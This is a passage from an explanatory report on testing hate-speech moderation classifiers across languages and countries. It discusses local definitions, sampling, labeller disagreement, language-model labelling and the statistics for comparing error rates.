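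The Rabat test's main weakness as a moderation standard is that it was written for courts, which have time and can hear witnesses. A classifier that reads only a post's text can assess content and form, but it has little information about the speaker's standing or intent, or about what the audience may do. The threshold is also deliberately high. The Rabat Plan distinguishes criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil suit, and both from lawful speech that still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Most rude comments belong in the last group. The Nairobi reader who called a governor's defenders fools was not advocating hatred of a national, racial or religious group, so the test does not help the editor decide whether to allow the word "fool".

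OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* nonetheless recommends the test to social media companies. Companies that use it will still need people with local knowledge. The Oversight Board had to ask experts what Kenyans meant by "tugeges" before it could decide whether removing the word was necessary.

### Rules made for a place, and rules made with its people

TikTok adapts some policies to each region. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but allow it if it came from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, while Tanzanians could not. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied to which country, and some could not recall the details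 when the researchers asked.

TikTok still writes these rules itself. On the large platforms, a Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans reviewed most Kiswahili content, including posts by Tanzanians. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site with three million users, relies less on automation and has moderators review posts from their own country. Its users seemed satisfied, though nobody knows whether the method would work on a much larger site.

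A more ambitious proposal is to have the affected communities help write the definitions. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners who worked on the same four languages or on detecting harmful content in Indian languages. A Kenyan researcher told them that "it matters who is defining hate speech". The researcher's team had counted "us" against "them" claims of ethnic superiority as hate speech, but Twitter had left such posts up.

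A researcher working on Tamil wrote labelling guidelines with feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment. They recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burkas, and "you are my sweetheart", sent by a stranger, as part of the harassment that Indian women face online. The researcher said that the gig workers companies hire, who are usually men, would rate the second message harmless. The case for community rules rests on examples like this one, where the targets of abuse know something that a policy team abroad, or a man in the same city, does not.

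### Would more data be enough?

Shahid and colleagues argue that more labelled data alone would not fix moderation's failures in these languages, which researchers often attribute to a shortage of such data. Their case is partly about definitions and partly about how models process language, and one part is stronger than the other.

The argument about definitions is convincing because if labellers consider "you are my sweetheart" harmless, ten times as many labels from them will only make a model more confident about letting it through. A startup founder gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. A model trained on everyone's labels learns an average of the two readings, and more labels of the same kind only make that average more precise. Recording where each writer and labeller lives might solve this. That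 is also more data, but somebody has to realise that region matters before collecting it.

The linguistic argument is weaker. Quechua builds long words from meaningful parts. For example, *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). Language models first cut text into pieces, usually according to how often strings of letters occur together. A model that has seen little Quechua may cut this word in the wrong places and learn from meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist reported much better results from software that cut words according to grammar. But the linguist also said that counting frequencies works well for English because English has so much data, which suggests that much more Quechua text would help too.

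Some of the interviewees' other examples come from older technology. One interviewee described software that reduced a Tamil word for nipples to a root meaning "sprout", so the classifier missed sexual harassment. Current language models do not reduce words to roots in this way, but Sabadin and colleagues' results for Arabic and for Hindi in Latin letters showed that the difficulty persists in some cases even with better models.

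Interviews cannot establish how much of the error comes from each cause, and none of these 22 people reported an experiment that separated the causes. A researcher could run one by training two copies of the same model, one with 10,000 additional labels that follow the company's definition and the other with 10,000 that follow a definition written with local people. Scoring both on new posts labelled by the community would show how much the definition matters. Until someone does this, the only well-supported version of the claim is the narrower one that data collected under a bad definition cannot correct that definition.

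### Several standards side by side

People do not always have to agree on what counts as rude. Reddit lets each community set its own rules, which volunteer moderators enforce, so a forum for crude jokes and a forum for bereaved parents can treat the same comment differently. Individuals can also set their own limits, an approach that *Take the Power Back* (2026) explores for hate speech on Instagram. Individual limits let a reader hide every insult without deciding what anyone else may read.

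People within smaller groups still disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. Moderators disputed one case in seven, often because they could not tell what a user intended. Separate standards also take more work to validate, since a system that applies ten of them needs ten sets of labels and has ten error rates.

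More seriously, personal settings protect only the person who uses them. Professor Meareg could have hidden every post about himself, but strangers would still have read where he worked. Side-by-side standards therefore suit insults and crude language, which mainly harm the people who see them, but not incitement or the publication of someone's address.

### When "local" means the powerful

Anyone who asks for a local standard has to say which local people will set it. The government may claim to speak for the country, and the largest religious or ethnic group may assume that everyone shares its sensitivities. Elswah and colleagues warn that rules fitted to national norms can suppress speech about women's rights, sexuality and politics. An Indian social media company told them that it banned Tamil-language criticism of Periyar, a philosopher widely admired in South India, but allowed such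 criticism in other Indian languages. The Tamil rule protects a revered figure from debate, whereas in human rights law the purpose of restricting hate speech is to protect people.

The Rabat experts similarly found that governments often failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A government that runs its own fact-checking unit may gain comparable power to decide what counts as false. CDT lists respect for national laws among the advantages of JamiiForums' approach, but it is an advantage only where those laws are fair.

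Hiring local people does not solve the problem either. During the Tigray war, moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how their teams labelled ethnic hate speech, while moderators from minorities had little say. Shahid and colleagues cite Iyer (2025), *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, for this. The underlying study drew on interviews with 15 moderators, according to Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, so it is good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does.

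Experts on a language do not necessarily represent its speakers. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that several of the Indians they interviewed about Tamil were probably from upper castes, and that some researchers on Quechua were not Indigenous. They also suggest that governments require platforms to recruit moderators locally, and cite India's 2021 rules, which make large platforms appoint compliance staff in the country. Such staff bring local knowledge, but the authorities can also pressure them in ways they cannot pressure someone in California.

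The dispute over "tugeges" shows both the objection and the best reply to it. Kenyan politicians often seek votes along ethnic lines, and violence after a disputed election killed about 1,200 people in 2008. The word became popular during the 2022 election as a term for Kikuyus who supposedly voted without thinking. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili-speaking markets in January 2024, translating it as "retarded Kikuyu". The deleted comment was about Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu and former deputy president, who had endorsed Raila Odinga, a Luo, for a post at the African Union.

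Kenyan institutions disagreed about the word. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body, said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban it. In 2024 the commission called the word hurtful and dehumanising but did not include it in its lexicon of hate speech. A civil society group, the National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation, defended such words as part of political debate. Experts told the Oversight Board that people now used the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. Meta took the word off its list in mid-2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. Meta had made a similar mistake earlier. It removed posts with more than 1.1 million views for containing "İngiliz uşağı", a Turkish political insult, then accepted that the term did not belong on its list, according to the Oversight Board.

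Localists can reply that an American company was more restrictive than the Kenyan government in this dispute. The company banned a word that a state commission had only advised against, and Kenyan organisations helped to correct that decision. On this view, companies that consult too narrowly should consult more widely. The Oversight Board has told Meta to seek regular input, country by country, from the minorities that slurs target. Elswah and colleagues want users to be able to challenge local norms that violate human rights.

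The reply works well for Kenya, where independent groups can contradict a state commission in public. It works less well where a minority cannot organise safely, or where a dominant caste denies that the words it uses are insulting. Even in the Kenyan case, the Board relied on experts and four public comments, and it cited no survey of the Kikuyu people whom the word describes. In the most defensible arrangement, therefore, human rights law would set limits that no local majority can override, local people would decide what words mean within those limits, and personal settings would deal with ordinary rudeness.

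### Settling the standard before testing

The validator should consult the people whom the speech targets, including the less powerful among them, such as women and members of oppressed castes. It should also consult people whose posts the rule might remove and speakers from every country where the system will run. Some of those consulted must be independent of the government, which can give evidence but should have no veto. If members of a group cannot speak safely, they can take part confidentially or from abroad. Everyone consulted should be paid. The Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that Google had proposed that Quechua experts work for it without pay.

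The validator then writes down the standard in enough detail for a stranger to apply it. A record for "tugeges" might look like this:

| What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Intimidation of Kikuyu people because of their ethnicity |
| A violation | "Tugeges have no right to live in this town" |
| Not a violation | "Only tugeges still believe this party's promises" |
| An unclear case | A politician calls all Kikuyu voters tugeges at a rally |
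| Action | Remove violations; send unclear cases to a Kenyan reviewer who reads Kikuyu |
| Decision | Who took part, who objected and why, and any request from the government |
| Next review | Three months before an election, or at once if violence breaks out |

When people disagree, the validator should find out whether the dispute is about how a word is used or about what a society should tolerate. Counting recent posts can settle a dispute about use. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) requires staff to assess at least 50 pieces of content before they list a word. If 30 of 50 randomly chosen posts use it as an ethnic attack, the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. With 240 of 400, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. The posts have to be recent because a word's meaning can change, as that of "tugeges" did within about three years.

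Counting cannot settle a disagreement about values, so a panel should decide it and publish its reasons. Neither the company, the state nor any one ethnic or religious group should hold a majority on the panel. It can apply the three requirements of Article 19, especially by asking whether something milder than removal would work. The Oversight Board recommended letting users correct a post that might break the hate speech rules. In Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), the company replied that it already had comparable features, including a short course that erases a user's first strike. But users take the course after Meta has removed their post, so it would not have kept the Kenyan comment online.

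If the panel cannot agree, the post should stay up unless the Rabat factors point to probable violence, in which case the platform can limit its spread while people investigate. Meta's default is stricter. When reviewers lack the context to tell how someone is using a listed word, they lean towards treating it as a violation. The panel should record the default it adopts, with a date and a version number. If it later changes the rule, someone has to relabel the affected test posts before comparing the new error rate with the old one.

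## Building a local test set and choosing who labels it

Once a panel has written down what counts as a violation, the validator has to choose posts to test the classifier on and people to label them. Either choice can change the result as much as switching classifiers.

### Keyword samples and random samples

Hateful posts are rare, so researchers usually search for them by keyword. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) drew 30,000 tweets at random from Nigerian users and found that 49 of them, or 0.16%, were hateful. At that rate, a team has to label about 600 tweets to find a hateful one. When the same researchers searched with a list of slurs and names of ethnic, religious and other groups, about a third of the tweets they labelled were hateful.

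The cheaper keyword sample is misleading, because about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords. It also leaves out most of the ordinary tweets that a classifier has to distinguish from hateful ones. The researchers' classifier, trained on Nigerian tweets, reached an average precision of 83% to 90% on specially selected tweets but only 34% on random ones.

Average precision is based on a ranking of every post by its score, starting with the one the classifier considers most likely to be hateful. For each hateful post, we calculate the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If the hateful posts come first, fourth and tenth, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 60%. A random order would score about the same as the prevalence of hateful posts, so 34% is roughly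 200 times better than chance on the Nigerian tweets. It is still too low for deleting posts without review, because at every threshold the classifier either missed at least half of the hateful tweets or was wrong in at least half of its flags.

A ranking of this quality can still help human reviewers. Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. If moderators read the top-scoring 1%, about 9,200 a day, they would see about 60% of the hateful tweets. To see 76%, they would have to read ten times as many. *NAIJAHATE* also shows that the local training mattered, because a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you?" in which one word is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

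*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an experiment in Nigeria, used the same Nigerian classifier to find people who spread ethnic hate. People were eligible if they had posted, shared or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and probably targeted an ethnic group. When the researchers checked 50 eligible users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. That may be accurate enough for selecting participants, but if a platform suspended accounts by the same rule, up to one in five suspensions would be wrong.

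### Performance in twelve random samples

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, extended this kind of test to much of the world. They started with the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. "Offensive" covered insults and swearing that did not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

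Across the classifiers, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test for known weaknesses. A large part of the problem was offensive tweets, which were at least two and a half times as common as hateful ones in every sample, often contained the same swear words, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech to object to it.

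If the only problem were that developers build classifiers for Americans, the United States should come first. It came third of the four countries.

| | India | Nigeria | United States | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of tweets | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Average precision, best classifier for that country | 42.9% | 30.9% | 12.3% | 9.1% |
| Average precision, Perspective | 42.9% | 8.6% | 12.3% | 9.1% |

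Results were just as uneven across languages. The best classifier for French reached 37.7%, while the best for English reached only 10.1%, about the same as for Arabic. The five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three 9.3%, but English was much closer to the lower average.

The country ranking depends partly on which classifier was used and how common hate was in each country. Nigeria came second because of the classifier from *NAIJAHATE*, which had an advantage because HateDay's labelling guidelines drew partly on those used to label its training data. When Perspective is used in all four countries, Nigeria comes last. India also had far more hate to find. Perspective did about 25 times better than a random order in India and about 45 times better in Kenya, although such ratios make a classifier look better where hate is rare.

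Tonneau and colleagues offer another explanation for India's lead. In the Indian sample, 41% of the hate targeted religion, mostly attacking Muslims, and academic datasets about India cover the country's main targets fairly well. In the American sample, much of the hate was political, which English-language datasets seldom include. The researchers compared the targets in existing datasets with those in each of the twelve samples, and found that the best classifier performed better where the match was closer (correlation 0.76). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance (−0.47).

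There are only twelve samples, and some overlap because many English tweets come from Americans. A rough calculation that ignores the overlap puts the true correlation between performance and matching targets between 0.33 and 0.93, and that between performance and the amount of data between −0.82 and 0.14. More data of the existing kind is therefore unlikely to help much, which supports Shahid and colleagues' argument about definitions. The evidence that matching targets causes better performance is weaker, because India had both a good match and the most hate. Even so, a validator can cheaply compare the groups attacked locally with those in a classifier's training data, and should do so before paying for more labels.

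HateDay is also limited to text from one platform on one day in 2022. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so if a classifier caught 25 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 91%. HateDay tested publicly available classifiers, not the platforms' private ones, and the two general-purpose language models it tested were small ones from 2024.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) have since addressed some of these problems with a larger test in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day and added OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much more capable model. GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. The best conventional classifiers had the same problem at every threshold, but they ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were in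 the top 3.2%. If that held for a Nairobi editor with 5,000 comments a day, she could find about half of the hateful ones by reading the 160 ranked highest. GPT-5.1 is no longer current and was given no labelled examples to learn from, so a validator should repeat the test with the system the platform plans to use.

The newer study found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages, compared with HateDay's average of 0.7% across languages and countries. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. HateDay counted attacks on people for their politics, which made up 66% of the hate in its German sample, whereas the newer study followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect political views. A validator has to check that two studies used the same definition before comparing their prevalence figures.

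### How many posts to label

Prevalence affects precision even more here than it did in the heated and calm comment sections. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows its results on 20,000 posts at the prevalence HateDay found in Kenya and India, and at 31%, the average in English-language hate speech datasets.

| | Kenya | India | Academic dataset |
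|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 40 (0.2%) | 340 (1.7%) | 6,200 (31%) |
| Hateful and flagged | 32 | 272 | 4,960 |
| False positives | 998 | 983 | 690 |
| Precision | 32 of 1,030 (3%) | 272 of 1,255 (22%) | 4,960 of 5,650 (88%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 88% precision for a classifier even if 97 of every 100 posts it flags in Kenya are harmless. That classifier flags one in 20 harmless posts. For half of its Kenyan flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one in 600.

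At such a low prevalence, a random test sample would need about 100,000 Kenyan posts to include 200 hateful ones, and three people would have to read each post. Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring posts, then weighting the results to correct for it, takes less work. Suppose a validator collects a million random posts and runs the classifier on all of them. She labels 2,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring posts and 8,000 of the remaining 990,000. Each labelled post in the first group represents five posts, and each in the second represents about 124. If she finds 200 hateful posts in the first sample and eight in the second, she can estimate that there are 1,000 hateful posts in the high-scoring group and about 990 in the rest. By that estimate, about half of the hateful posts are in the classifier's top 1%.

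The eight posts are the weak point, because chance alone could have produced anything from about four to 16. The share in the top 1% could therefore be as low as a third or as high as 70%. The validator should spend any extra money on labelling low-scoring posts, because they contain the misses. She should also use several different classifiers to choose the high-scoring posts, so that the test doesn't favour the one she is testing.

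A random sample of posts shows what people write, which differs from what they see. The 2026 study therefore drew a second sample in each language, in which tweets with more likes, replies and shares were more likely to appear. A platform that wants to reduce exposure to hate needs both samples.

### How much labellers disagree

The calculations so far assume that everyone can tell which posts are hateful. Lee, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), using CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Five people in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Australian and British labels matched most often (83.7%), and Singaporean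 and South African labels least often (74%). In one post, the writer complained that Malays, Singapore's largest minority, were "holier than thou". Most Australian and British labellers called it hate speech, but most Singaporean labellers did not.

Nationality clearly matters, but the same study suggests it is not the main source of disagreement. The researchers shuffled the 25 labels for each post into random groups of five, ignoring nationality. Two random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Grouping by country therefore added only about two percentage points to the 19 points of disagreement between random groups, or seven points for Singapore and South Africa. The random groups mixed nationalities, so this somewhat understates the effect of country.

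In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) found an even smaller difference with many more people. They asked 4,309 participants in 21 countries to rate how offensive English comments were. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region, and 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions. When they grouped participants by moral values instead, one group reached 0.18, higher than any region, although others fell as low as 0.07. They also cite a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues titled *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

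This is a serious objection to the idea that each country needs its own labels. But the D3CODE comments came from Jigsaw's collections, and the researchers chose half of them because earlier raters had been likely to disagree. All the participants also said they read English well. Local knowledge has little chance to matter with such material, since people can judge a quarrel on an English-language website without knowing Kenyan politics. In CREHate, countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from a mainly American dataset, but only 76.2% of those collected from the other four countries. They would probably disagree more about a word like "tugeges", which means nothing to most people outside Kenya.

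Given both findings, a validator needs labellers who know the place, and more than a handful of them. Suppose 40% of Kenyan readers consider a post hateful. A majority of three randomly chosen Kenyan readers would label it hateful 35% of the time. With 15 labellers, the chance falls to 21%. Most posts don't need 15 labellers, so the validator can start with three and add more where they disagree.

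### When the same score means different things

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate comments from 0 to 10 for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. The Indian participants rated ableist comments 7.0 on average, compared with 6.5 for the Americans. The two groups' ratings were moderately correlated (0.55).

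The Indian raters may have used higher numbers in general rather than being more sensitive to ableism. They also gave higher scores to harmless comments, 2.4 against 1.1, and their explanations were often more forgiving. They paid more attention to what the speaker intended and often wanted to educate the person. If they did use higher numbers in general, the ratings lack measurement equivalence, the property that a score means the same thing in two populations. A platform that removed everything above 6 would then be applying a different rule in each country. Before comparing average scores, a validator can ask both groups what they would do about each comment, such as leave it, reply to it or remove it.

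### What a majority vote removes

Most teams reduce several people's labels to one by majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of this in HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowd-workers. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three workers thought the post was harmful and disagreed only about whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

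Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The workers had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and people who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words. They seem to have read the post the same way but applied different thresholds. With three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from culture or personal taste.

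A classifier trained on the majority's labels was right on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones, a difference not visible in its overall accuracy of 69%. The researchers then tried to keep the disagreement in the training data. One version was trained on the proportion of workers who had chosen each label, and did no better. Another was trained to predict how each of 106 workers would label a post, and averaged those predictions. Its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%, but it was less confident when it was wrong about posts on the borderline between hateful and offensive, so an operator could send its uncertain cases to a person.

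The evidence comes from small models and one older dataset, and newer models may do better. As with the Wikipedia labels, some "errors" on disputed posts are judgements that other labellers would share. No training method can fix that, so the validator has to deal with it in the test set. She should keep every individual label, report accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed posts, and score the classifier against each group of labellers. A classifier that agrees with 85% of labels from the ethnic majority but 60% from the minority a slur targets might look acceptable on average.

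### Choosing and instructing the labellers

Labellers can follow detailed rules or use their own judgement. HateDay used strict rules. Its labellers practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.7, and all three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Most random tweets are plainly harmless, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Practising until everyone agrees may also teach people to ignore their objections to the rules.

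Strict rules are still right for the main test, which checks whether the classifier applies the panel's written standard. A second group can label a few hundred of the same posts without a definition. If these people keep calling a harmless-looking phrase abusive, as Tamil-speaking women might with "you are my sweetheart" from a stranger, the panel may have missed a form of abuse and would need to change its definition before anyone blames the classifier.

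The largest effort to recruit African labellers produced *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tweets in fifteen languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yorùbá and isiZulu. The usual crowd-working websites have few speakers of these languages, so the researchers trained native speakers themselves and appointed another native speaker to check the work in each language. To find keywords, they also asked social media influencers to collect abusive terms anonymously from their followers.

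Many of the tweets found with the Hausa keywords were harmless, partly because of words like *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A labeller who knew only one region's usage might have misread tweets from the other. For seven of the languages, the whole team was three people, which is very few to represent every region, religion and age group. *NAIJAHATE* had four labellers, two women and two men, drawn from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani.

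Agreement in AfriHate ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The high figures are partly due to the team picking out likely abuse before the main labelling. The team also used a version of kappa that usually gives higher values when one label is much more common than the others, so the numbers are not comparable with CREHate's. AfriHate can help train a classifier, but it can't show how precise one would be in use because it relied on keywords and preselection. About 45% of its Amharic tweets are hateful, far more than in any random sample described here. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built on the data to remove posts automatically.

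Speaking the language may not be enough to qualify someone as a labeller. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to judge posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. Members of the group in question and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders were usually more likely to call a post toxic, but they more often overlooked harm to Asian Americans. The posts were machine-written, so the percentage may differ for posts written by people. A validator should still recruit labellers from the groups she consulted about the standard.

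Labellers from the targeted groups will have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend fair pay, clear warnings, mental health support and the freedom to decline. The experience of the moderators in Nairobi is reason enough to adopt these measures, and also to limit how many hateful posts each person sees in a day.

### Whether language models may label

Using a language model to label the posts may not avoid these difficulties, because its labels can match one country's judgments better than another's. In CREHate, GPT-4 matched the American majority on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. Telling it to judge whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not help. Phutane and Vashistha found that American models rated ableist comments as more harmful than disabled people in either the US or India did, while several Indian models rated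 them as less harmful. All the models were more lenient when the same comments were in Hindi. Some of these models are now old, but newer ones also need to be checked against local people's labels.

Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, tested eight openly available models on comments from Singapore. On 211 deliberately difficult comments, the best model's agreement with human labels was 0.42 and the worst model's was 0.17. On 89 more typical comments, the best model reached 0.91. It could handle obvious cases, which are most of what a platform sees, but was unreliable on the ones that people argue about. Its agreement also varied by language, from 1.00 in English to 0.89 in Chinese and 0.65 in Malay. The study used machine translations into English as a common text for labelling, which may have hidden some of what the Chinese and Malay comments meant.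 The 89 comments are also far too few to show how much hate the model missed among the 1.76 million that mentioned one of the groups Ferrara studied.

A model can therefore help choose which posts people should label and flag labels that may need rechecking. People should decide the final labels in the test set, above all for disputed posts. If a validator can't have people label every post and uses a model for the easy ones, she should check a random sample of the model's labels in each language. She should also avoid using the model she is testing, or a closely related one, because any error the two shared would count as a correct answer.

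## Comparing errors across languages and dialects

A validator with a labelled test set can measure how often a system is wrong in each language. She has to report both false positives and misses, because a system that detects nothing in a language also produces no false positives.

Sabadin and colleagues show how this happens with a list of offensive words that covers more than fifty languages. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, but the test sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. The list therefore missed every hateful Hindi sentence, but it also flagged none of the harmless ones, compared with 53% of the harmless English ones. A report on false positives alone would have made Hindi speakers look the best treated.

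Counting only misses is just as misleading. In the same test, the guard model PolyGuard missed fewer than 1% of hateful English sentences but flagged 61% of harmless ones. Published averages can hide both problems. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 test collections in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found that they often relied on translated English prompts and combined many languages into one score. They recommend reporting results separately for each language and giving equal attention to false positives.

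### Paired test cases

Pairs of similar sentences help testers find out whether a system is responding to a sentence's meaning or just to a word in it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A good system flags only the first. If it flags both, it is probably reacting to the word "hate".

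HateCheck, the set of test sentences on which HateDay's classifiers did so well, uses this method in English. Its 29 kinds of test include hateful statements without slurs, replies that quote hate speech to object to it, swearing for emphasis, and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed for use among themselves. In 2021 its developers tested four systems with it. All four classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they were right about only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs, probably because training data contains many examples of harmless swearing but few of slurs used harmlessly.

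*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten more languages, with 36,582 sentences written by native speakers. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents for the English examples. Yet outside English, many of the moderation errors involve words that have both a harmless and a hateful use, such as *aboki* in Nigeria and *tugeges* in Kenya.

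A validator can fill this gap with pairs of sentences from the panel's record. "Tugeges have no right to live in this town" and "Only tugeges still believe this party's promises" both use the disputed word, but only the first breaks the rule, because it threatens Kikuyu people. The validator should also write pairs whose sentences mix languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six kinds of multilingual test to a Hindi test suite, and every model tested did very poorly on them, though those models are now old.

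Writing paired examples is much cheaper than searching for rare hateful posts. The pairs can reveal what a system gets wrong, but measuring its precision in use requires a random sample of real posts.

### The October 2026 protocol

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston built a full procedure for comparing languages around such pairs. All three have ties to Tuteliq AB, a Swedish company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. They argue that moderation systems should look for what a message does instead of the words it uses. Tuteliq takes a similar approach, so they have an interest in that argument, although they tested none of its products. The procedure itself can be applied to any system, and it has eight steps:

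1. Native speakers write or check the test cases, because machine-translated sentences differ from what people really write.
2. Each harmful case gets a harmless counterpart that shares as many of its words as possible.
3. For every language and dialect, the tester reports false positives and misses, with the number of cases and a margin of error. She also reports how well the system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, and compares this with native speakers' accuracy.
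4. The main result is the gap between the best- and worst-served languages at a fixed threshold, next to the gap that chance alone would produce.
5. Harm without any offensive words gets its own group of cases.
6. Communities that mix languages or scripts get test cases that do the same.
7. The tester states who labelled the cases, how they are connected to the community and how they settled disagreements.
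8. Developers never train on the test cases, and the tester replaces them regularly as slang changes.

The fifth step covers messages like "Don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old might get from an older sibling planning a surprise present or from an adult stranger. The posts about Professor Meareg in Ethiopia would also belong in this group. A test for such messages has to include the sender and the situation, and Sabadin and colleagues have not found a public dataset for grooming, coercion or scams that includes them.

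### How large a gap chance produces

The fourth step is necessary because measured error rates differ by chance even when the true rates are equal. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the validator tests 100 cases per language. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about 3.1 standard errors apart, so the validator would see a gap of about 9 points between languages with the same true error rate.

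Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different test sizes. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, when every language has a true error rate of 10%.

| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

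Quadrupling the number of cases per language halves the gap expected by chance between the highest and lowest measured error rates. Adding languages widens the gap, and so do higher error rates, up to 50%. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 50% and were tested on 100 cases each, the gap would be about 15 points.

Statisticians often get a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and seeing how much the result varies. This works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest rates because that gap can't be negative. In the simulations, the resulting 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

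Shuffling the results works better. The validator pools all 1,000 results, randomly assigns 100 to each of the ten languages, and records the gap. After repeating this several thousand times, she knows what gaps chance produces. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the system probably does serve some languages worse than others.

She also has to decide how many cases to collect. If the usual error rate is 10%, she needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language where it is 20%, and about 800 to detect one where it is 15%. She needs that many harmful cases to measure misses, plus the same number of harmless cases to measure false positives. For ten languages, she therefore needs 4,000 cases to detect the 10-point difference and 16,000 to detect the 5-point one, and more for each dialect or type of harm she wants to compare.

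These numbers apply only if the test cases are independent. Eight versions of one sentence that differ only in the ethnic group they name provide little more evidence than one version. Multilingual HateCheck has about 20 sentence templates per language for hate without slurs or insults, so the gap that chance would produce there is about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. A validator with a limited budget should therefore pay for new sentences before more versions of existing ones.

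### Five systems in eleven languages

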